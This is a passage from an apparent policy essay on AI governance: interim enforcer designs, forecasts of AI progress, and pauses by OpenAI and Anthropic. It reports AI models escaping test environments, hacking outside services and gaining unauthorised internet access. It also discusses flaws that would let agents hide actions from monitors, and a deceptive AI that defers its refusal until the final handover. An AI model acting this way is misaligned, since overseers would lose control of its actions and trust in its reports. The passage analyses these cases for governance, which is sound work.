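The leader must not be able to switch off the AI that restrains it, but people need some way to stop that AI if it goes wrong. Kill switches shared among governments, like those in MacAskill's draft project, would make it harder for one government to act alone. But shutting down the enforcer could also free the leader from its obligations. One solution would be to stop the most powerful models at the same time as the enforcer, so that nobody could gain an advantage by disabling it. This would disrupt hospitals and power grids if they relied on those models, so the founders would have to keep essential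 services on separate systems.

### Designs that keep the terms revisable

An amendment clause would require the AI to accept any change that passed an agreed procedure. The AI would have to check that the votes were genuine and that nobody had coerced the voters. A harder problem is that people might keep the right to change the rules but never want to use it, which MacAskill considers one of the central forms of lock-in. A government could create millions of AI citizens that admired the interim terms, or encourage people to fix their own loyalties permanently. The second stage would then confirm whatever the government wanted, even if every vote was honest. The founders could ban new digital voters and forbid members to alter citizens' political beliefs during the interim period, but enforcing the second rule would require access to very private parts of people's lives.

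Dividing control among several AI systems reduces the danger from any one of them. Forethought suggests that governments buy military AI from several providers, partly to make coups harder. If three systems each have an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading the expiry clause, the chance that a majority misreads it is only about 0.03 per cent. If they all share the same flaw, the chance stays at 1 per cent. For systems from companies that use similar data and training methods, the chance would probably be somewhere in between, so the parties should choose systems from developers with different methods.

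The people in charge of the systems could also collude. If the second stage would force several governments to share power with outsiders, they might all prefer to keep the interim terms. Divided control can become permanent even without collusion. MacAskill points out that if defence becomes much easier than attack, each country may be able to keep whatever it holds indefinitely. An expiry clause would then achieve little unless the enforcer already controlled the assets due to be transferred.

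The third design is automatic expiry, in which the AI's authority ends on a set date unless the parties renew it. By contrast, the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* has unlimited duration under Article XV. Automatic expiry makes it harder for the interim rulers to stay in power by doing nothing, but they could use the interim period to secure their future position.

The parties would also have good reasons to renew. MacAskill notes that the surveillance that rulers used to protect their power could also reduce real dangers, such as widely available biological weapons. The parties might be afraid to switch off a system that had kept them safe for five years. Renewal would also be cheap. Finnveden and colleagues argue that once a society has paid the fixed costs of monitoring AI and enforcing agreements, making its institutions many times more stable might cost little extra. A temporary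 enforcer could therefore become very hard to remove, because each extension would make the next one easier.

Hanson's objection to the central power behind a long reflection applies here too. He adds that a power strong enough to limit competition between societies could itself make values converge and stop changing. This could happen even without an AI takeover, because governments would create the central power deliberately.

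To reduce this danger, the founders could separate the enforcer's protective work from its political authority. A narrow system could keep detecting biological weapons after the interim board had lost its power to govern. The founders could also make the board give up its powers one at a time, starting in the first year with a minor one, such as control of a single data centre. If the AI did not hand it over, or the strongest member interfered, the other members would find out while they might still be able to respond. A deceptive AI or a patient government could pass these early tests and refuse only the last and most important handover, so the board should give up its most dangerous powers well before the final date.

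## Whether fast AI progress leaves time for two stages

Every safeguard against the strongest party has to be in place before that party pulls far ahead, so a two-stage settlement needs time as well as good terms. Intelsat's second stage took four years from the first conference to entry into force, and AI could change a great deal in that time.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, counted in the time they take a person. According to its paper *When AI builds itself* (2026), that length now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Over four years, the newer rate would produce 12 doublings, a 4,096-fold increase, and the older rate about seven, a 116-fold increase. Starting from tasks that take a person 16 hours, AI would reach tasks that take about 33 years of full-time work at the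 newer rate, or nearly a year at the older one.

| Process | Time | Growth in task length, doubling every seven months | Growth, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's proposed AI convention | 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Negotiating the Antarctic mining ban | About 1 year | 3-fold | 8-fold |
| South Africa's Constitutional Assembly | 2 years | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| Intelsat's definitive arrangement | 4 years | 116-fold | 4,096-fold |
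| A five-year interim term | 5 years | 380-fold | 32,768-fold |

The last row applies to interim arrangements that let AI development continue, such as MacAskill's joint project. An effective compute cap would slow the growth.

Ratification added to the delay from negotiations. Intelsat's delegates took 27 months to agree on a text, and governments took another 21 months to bring it into force. Ratifying the Antarctic mining ban took more than six years.

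### What the time horizon measures

The figures on task length come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the agent's chance of success, which falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which that chance is 50 per cent.

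METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR times people who are new to the task, as a freelance contractor would be, so an employee who knew the project would be quicker. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third of them and always failed at another third.

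*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling time of seven months since 2019 and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) retested 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 on the old set. Over four years, the faster rate would produce a 2,300-fold increase rather than a 460-fold one.

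The longest time estimates are the least reliable. METR can't find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half unless the model fails some of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for this model was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

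METR's November update to its time horizon plot includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

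### Why extrapolation is weak evidence

Increasing task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

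This might explain some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024, when the best models were crossing the easy stretch, but not the growth since. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 40 minutes in December 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three and a half months. Even the low end of METR's interval implies doubling about every five months.

Nobody can tell from the curve when growth will slow. METR fits an exponential because it matches the data better than the alternatives, but notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, but accepts that shortages of chips or electricity, or the need for a new idea, could cause one.

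The tasks are also tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the chart with records of how AI companies use their own models. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Projections from benchmark scores give task lengths 41 and 33 times greater, respectively. He also says OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October.

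OpenAI's figures still show rapid improvement. Its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

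AI's performance on real work probably lags far behind its performance on the benchmark, but the lag gives governments less time than its size suggests. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if performance on real work doubled every four months, as it does on the benchmark, it would reach the benchmark's present level in about 20 months. If it improves much more slowly, as Naam argues, governments have longer.

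### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic checking whether AI had begun to speed up AI research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason.

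CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's rough estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. This implies that Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. He also thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. OpenAI has gained 16.4 points a year on a similar index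 since August 2025, only about 17 per cent more than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates for the industry's best models since late 2024.

Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may be exaggerating, and even a 12-fold gain in productivity is compatible with progress only twice as fast. If AI sped up 55 per cent of the research process 12-fold and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would go twice as fast. Making that 55 per cent instantaneous would raise the overall speedup only to 2.2 times. Further acceleration would have to come from speeding up the remaining work, such as choosing directions and waiting for experiments. METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year.

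In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the report's findings strongly suggest that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but are only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. That acceleration requires better AI to supply more research labour, the labour to produce more useful research without much more computing power, and the research to produce better AI. The first link looks much stronger to him than before. The second is less certain, because researchers might still run short of computing power for experiments later on.

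### Slow and fast forecasts

In a survey from April and May 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, if this happens, the median expert expects AGI in 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate prediction records, expect it in 2047. The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

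The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects fast progress. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI can complete software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take them more than a year by the end of 2027. In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

Observers disagree about whether that scenario is on schedule. Naam finds that it overestimates the length of real research tasks more than 100-fold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario, and that AI that can improve itself without people is less than a year away by naive extrapolation. Both could be right, because AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks under supervision long before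 it can do a long one alone. The speed of research matters more for a settlement than the length of the tasks AI can do alone, because it determines how soon the balance of power changes.

A five-year interim period starting in 2027 would end 18 years before AGI if the median expert is right that AGI will arrive in 2050. The members would know little more than when they started, and they would have to either renew the interim terms several times or agree on definitive terms too early. MacAskill's draft treaty has the same problem, because its final deadline of 2045 would still come five years before AGI.

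If AI could improve itself by 2028, most of the interim board's term would come after the change that the second stage was meant to address. The board would have to govern the intelligence explosion itself, and by 2032 the leading country might not need anyone's agreement.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think such rapid change is likely once AI can do the work of human researchers. In their Forethought paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that a century of technological progress could then take a decade, even if AI did not improve itself and developers stopped adding computing power. At that rate, a five-year term would contain half a century of change, and its founders would be like people in 1975 writing rules for the technology of 2025.

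In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill imagines the century after 1925 compressed in this way. The Manhattan Project would take three months from its start to Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American decisions, believed the US would probably have acted more aggressively if it had had only 24 hours. MacAskill accepts that progress would be uneven, with mathematics perhaps advancing quickly while new drugs still had to go through human trials. But human decisions would be among the slow parts.

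A five-year term is a reasonable compromise only if AGI arrives about halfway through it. A better rule would start the second stage when AI crosses a defined threshold, or on a set date if it hasn't crossed the threshold by then.

### MacAskill's one-month convention

MacAskill builds a proposal around such a threshold in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a note for Forethought. A panel of leading experts would decide when the intelligence explosion had begun, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines rather than binding criteria.

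The threshold has to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over and before any country is far stronger than the rest, so that other countries can still threaten to steal the leader's models, withhold essential equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons. It also has to come late enough that politicians can see the intelligence explosion coming and AI can help them deliberate.

The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month once the panel declared that the threshold had been crossed, and would hold a convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did nothing aggressive, such as stealing models. MacAskill is mainly thinking of China and some European countries. The United States would probably still have the final say, much as it largely wrote the United Nations Charter.

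The delegates would draft several treaties. Some would cover AI itself, including limits on further development, spending on safety, and how widely superintelligence should spread. Others would divide newly valuable resources, such as solar energy in space and deuterium (a fuel for nuclear fusion) in the oceans, and others would control new weapons. The delegates would also consider how to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police, how people would keep economic power without jobs, and what rights digital beings should have.

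MacAskill argues that a declared threshold would turn a gradual process into an event that politicians and the public could respond to. The pause would come when extra time was most valuable. If a month was too short, the delegates could extend it, or at least postpone particular decisions, such as those about claims in space. AI researchers could add pressure by agreeing to stop work after the threshold unless the United States kept its promise.

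### Objections to the convention

The leading country might refuse to pause. MacAskill replies that the convention would reduce the risk of theft, cuts in supplies or a pre-emptive attack. Political leaders might also fear an intelligence explosion that could remove them from power, and he does not think they act only in their country's narrow interest.

The treaties might also have no force once the United States had pulled ahead. MacAskill answers that the United States might keep them voluntarily, or that the delegates could agree to move further AI development into an international project. The first answer relies on goodwill. The second could work, but a month is very little time to set up such a project. Critics also point to the weakness of the League of Nations and the United Nations, and he replies that narrower treaties, such as those on chemical weapons and the ozone layer, have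 done better.

MacAskill concedes that the plan suits only medium-speed change, in which progress accelerates over several months or a few years. If the acceleration took days or weeks, it could be well under way before the delegates met. If it took decades, ordinary political processes could handle it, though he sees little harm in holding the convention anyway. His best guess is medium speed, and the acceleration METR found at Anthropic over a year is consistent with that so far.

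The leader also has to be more than a month ahead. MacAskill expects it will be, and Scher and Finke use estimates that put the American lead over China at six or seven months, which would be more than enough. But Anthropic has not released its best models, and companies elsewhere may have secret models too, so governments could misjudge the gap. The pause would also give laggards another month to steal models, although MacAskill thinks they would gain more by attending.

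A reader asked what would happen if no intelligence explosion came. Governments might neglect the dangers of gradual progress while waiting for a threshold that nobody ever declares, or the panel might declare it too early. The reader also saw a possible advantage, since countries that doubt an explosion will happen might promise more because they never expect to have to keep those promises.

Verification is a more serious problem than MacAskill's replies suggest. Anthropic, which supports the option of a pause, points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that earlier inspection systems took decades to build. Nobody could build such a system during a one-month pause, so countries would have to accept inspections well before the threshold. Otherwise, delegates would not know whether their rivals had stopped.

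MacAskill thinks the most compelling alternative is to write substantive rules now, but he expects a planned convention to also encourage early work, because think tanks would have an event to prepare for.

### Drafting in advance

MacAskill notes that most of the work on a new country's constitution often happens before its constitutional convention meets. Governments could likewise draft texts on space resources or inspections years ahead, with alternatives for the points they could not settle. Delegates could then spend their month choosing between those options. Scher and colleagues have already shown that a small team can write a complete agreement to halt AI development.

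Drafting an AI treaty in advance would not shorten ratification. The treaty could take effect on signature, as Intelsat's interim agreement did, or governments could ratify a framework before the threshold and authorise the convention to fill in specified parts. The framework option would require national parliaments to trust their delegates with a great deal of power, so the framework would need firm limits on what the convention could decide.

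### Automatic triggers

For a very fast intelligence explosion, MacAskill suggests that governments agree on the terms beforehand, so that the pause could begin as soon as AI crossed the threshold. It is difficult to decide when AI has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has already provided a small example of this difficulty.

Anthropic set itself a threshold at which AI would let it make two years of progress in one, and planned stronger security and monitoring by then. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic did not believe it had reached it. METR's best overall estimate was that progress had doubled in speed, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold.

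METR's investigation also took 11 weeks. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow by more than half while the experts were still deciding. A panel would therefore need continuous access to internal models and data, and developers could not have the right to withhold evidence from it.

A simple number would be quicker. OpenAI has proposed pacing development by perplexity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text during its basic training, so a lower score is better. Inspectors with access to the training run could read the score automatically, but it would not directly measure how much AI was speeding up research. Companies might also improve their models without changing the score.

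A trigger could combine the two methods. The pause would start automatically when a chosen measure reached a set threshold, and the experts would then have a week to cancel it. The threshold should be low, because a false alarm would delay development by only a few days, while failing to pause in time could deprive the weaker countries of their last chance to negotiate. But it should not be so low that governments start to ignore the trigger after repeated false alarms.

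### AI help with negotiation

MacAskill's convention depends on AI making delegates much more efficient. Current models can probably do part of the delegates' work, such as comparing drafts, calculating who could block a decision under each voting rule, and looking for contradictions. Such a check might have caught the missing consent rule in MacAskill's draft treaty. People can verify the results fairly easily, and AI has improved fastest on work that people or computers can check.

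The hardest judgements in a negotiation are difficult to check, including what is fair, what a rival will really accept and which concessions delegates' parliaments will tolerate. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new tests for AI, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Neither task is a negotiation, but the results suggest that delegates should not yet rely on AI's judgement about the main terms.

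This weakness may not last. Anthropic studied 129 moments chosen because a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model suggested a better next step than the researcher 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. But in a separate set where the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

Governments may also be slow to use AI advice. MacAskill expects companies to adopt it much faster than governments, which have stricter rules on privacy and purchasing and have to worry about whether handing decisions to machines is legitimate. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested running Congress around the clock with members working in shifts. MacAskill doubted that this would provide nearly enough time.

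Even perfect AI assistance would speed up only the talks, and governments would still need time to ratify the result. Delegations should start using AI advisers in ordinary negotiations now, so that they know how far to trust the advisers before they have only a month to decide.

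## What has happened to temporary limits on AI since 2023

MacAskill's convention depends on developers stopping at a threshold, and on somebody judging well when they may start again. Governments and companies have tried several temporary limits on AI since 2023, though nothing as ambitious as an international pause. Some never took effect; some expired or were lifted or repealed; some lasted longer or became stricter than planned; and the rest eroded, staying in force but losing their effect.

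### Two pauses in biology

Biology offers two earlier examples of a temporary limit that reached a second stage. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. The committee feared that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape. It also called for an international meeting early the next year. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with containment matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

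The second pause lasted much longer, more than three years. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. The pause was to last until officials had a policy for reviewing such work. NIH exempted several projects before lifting the pause in December 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another funding pause while officials wrote a replacement for that policy.

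Both pauses covered fairly small groups of researchers, many of whom depended on public grants. AI developers have private money and products to sell, and each fears that its rivals will keep going if it pauses.

### A six-month pause that nobody adopted

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and for governments to impose one if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed.

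No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signatories, founded the AI company xAI that same year and released its first model in November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that it was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done, for its own reasons, part of what the letter asked, so a gap in training is not necessarily a sign of restraint.

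The letter set a minimum length for the pause but included no mechanism for starting it. Since the pause was supposed to include everyone, each company could wait for the others to stop first. The letter also didn't specify how to judge whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", so a company that wanted to comply would have had to choose its own measure.

### Two commitments that their makers dropped

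President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any training run above 10^26 operations and about very large computing clusters. Under the order, these thresholds would apply only until the department set its own. The order did not limit training, but it would have given the government much of the information it needs to enforce a compute cap.

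The department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The interim thresholds had lasted less than fifteen months, and the second stage never took effect. Because an executive order needs no vote in Congress, a president can issue one quickly and the next president can revoke it just as quickly.

Anthropic's best-known limit on itself lasted about two and a half years. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The promise had a sensible exit condition, since training could resume once the safeguards were adequate. Anthropic dropped the promise in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026),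 the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that pausing alone could leave the most advanced AI to developers with weaker safeguards. This is a serious argument, and it is why the 2023 letter called for everyone to stop together. But the change made the promise weakest when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. It also shows how little outsiders can rely on a promise that a company can rewrite alone.

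### Europe's longer grace period

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

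The European Commission had argued that companies could not yet comply because the technical standards they needed were not ready. That may well be true, but delaying the duties until the standards are ready gives an industry that helps write those standards little reason to hurry. The temporary arrangement here was the period without duties, which European governments extended by sixteen months for most systems.

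A ratchet can therefore favour developers as easily as regulators. Lawmakers usually extend whatever is already in place, so it matters whether that is a limit or an exemption. The same law did add bans, from December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. These harms were obvious to voters, and few companies would have defended them in public.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

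OpenAI has published the most detailed record of a company stopping its own work. In a post of 20 July 2026, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, it disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model trained to work for long periods. The model had failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught.

Earlier that month, in a far more serious failure, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's statement of 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning,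 which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs continued during the pause while the largest remained on hold. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, when it announced that it would soon release Astra, its most capable model.

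On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and reached another company's chatbot. This time OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use much more broadly for its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

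| Limit | Start | Scope | Stated condition for ending it | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pause | After the July attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Stronger research security and wider monitoring | After two weeks |
| Hold on the largest run | After the July attack | One planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment | 28 August |
| Second pause | 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | 1 October |
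| Internet ban | 1 October | Frontier training | Better safeguards | No date set |

The second pause ended with a stricter rule. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, on an "offline world" of stored web pages instead. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the ban will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI has not explained what those safeguards would be, so it can keep the ban for years or lift it next month without contradicting what it has said.

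Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated setting where a model practises tasks, so a company can suspend some environments and continue training in the rest. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had maintained that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two statements are compatible, but whether a company has paused depends on what it counts as a pause.

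These measures do not seem to have slowed Anthropic much. METR found that the company's models had improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025, a period that covers the same months.

### How much the companies' own accounts can show

The 2026 pauses show that a leading developer can stop important work for days or weeks without losing its place in the industry, which was uncertain before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to slow one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI reports that the measures delayed its frontier research, and estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation used by the monitored activity.

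It is much harder to know whether the pauses made the models safe enough to continue. OpenAI itself decided when to pause, what the pause covered, what condition would end it and whether it had met that condition. Another model escaped 23 days after the large run restarted, which gives reason to doubt OpenAI's first decision to resume. During the second pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its research systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still offered limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Many of those weaknesses were presumably already there in August, when the company judged that it could safely resume.

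One could read the same events more favourably, since OpenAI was looking for such problems, noticed the second escape, stopped more of its work than before and fixed what it found. It also reported that its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

Outsiders can check only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

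OpenAI has proposed a better standard for restarting training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would do this with a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim. It resumed training three days after publishing the paper.

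The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier. Such a delay is a minor embarrassment for a company, but it would be far more serious under an international agreement, because a rival government would have kept to the pause for those weeks while the other side trained.

Companies also choose which pauses to publicise, so the public record doesn't show how often they quietly stopped a dangerous run, or found a problem and carried on. The known cases come from two American companies during one summer of alarming incidents, when both were preparing to sell shares to the public and had reasons to look responsible. These cases are too few and too closely related to give a success rate. They are also weak evidence of how a company would behave if stopping might lose it a decisive lead, since no company has yet faced that choice.

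### How a fixed compute cap erodes

No government has imposed a compute cap, so no one has observed one weaken as AI methods improve. Suppose that each year, better methods let developers do *g* times as much with the same computation. After *t* years, a cap of *C* allows a system that would have needed *C* × *g*^*t* at the start. After five years, developers could do 243 times as much with the same computation if efficiency tripled every year, or 7,776 times as much if it grew sixfold every year.

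The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. The next table applies these rates to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the level in both Miotti's draft and the MIRI agreement.

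| Yearly improvement | Basis | Gain after five years | Years until 10^24 FLOP does what 10^26 did at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Slow end of the interval | 20-fold | 7.8 |
| 2.8-fold | Central estimate | 181-fold | 4.4 |
| 3-fold | Central estimate, rounded up | 243-fold | 4.2 |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 1,024-fold | 3.3 |
| 5.3-fold | Fast end of the interval | 4,096-fold | 2.8 |
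| 6-fold | Slightly faster than the interval | 7,776-fold | 2.6 |

At the central estimate, a five-year cap at this level would allow models as capable as the 2025 frontier before it expired. One well-documented model, V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fits that rate. DeepSeek's published figures imply that it trained V3, released in December 2024, with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is roughly a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, and V3 did better on most tests. The comparison implies that training efficiency improved nearly threefold a year.

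There is good reason to think a cap would slow this down. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The improvements they tested in small models, together with others from published research, explained less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from advances that help more as training runs grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A cap would stop runs from growing, so developers would lose much of that benefit. The MIRI agreement would also restrict research on more efficient training.

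Other changes could speed up the erosion. Developers can improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it reason for longer, and a cap on training leaves much of this unrestricted. AI systems that speed up research could also find better training methods sooner. A range of twofold to sixfold a year seems reasonable for planning, though the true rate under a cap could be below that range.

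Members could respond by lowering the cap each year, as Miotti expected, but it would soon become hard to enforce. To offset a threefold yearly improvement for five years, they would have to reduce a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^21. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored, could do that much computation in about three days. If the yearly improvement were sixfold, the same chips could reach the lowered cap in about two hours. Inspectors would then have to monitor far smaller clusters, many of them in universities and ordinary businesses.

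Rising efficiency also magnifies the effect of relaxing the cap. If members let the cap double every year after a deadlock, and efficiency tripled every year, the limit would in practice become six times looser each year. Members should therefore first decide how much capability may increase, then calculate the cap that would produce that increase, using a new estimate of efficiency every year.

### Calls to slow down and the White House accord

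In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It recommended that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, outside evaluation, without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Employees also supported a slowdown in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

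The first step is the only one a company can act on alone, and the only one that does not slow anybody down. Coordinating the pace would require rivals to agree on limits, which might break competition law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The companies would probably need explicit legal permission to coordinate, and the government does not want them to slow down.

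The administration chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Under the accord, each company promises four layers of control:

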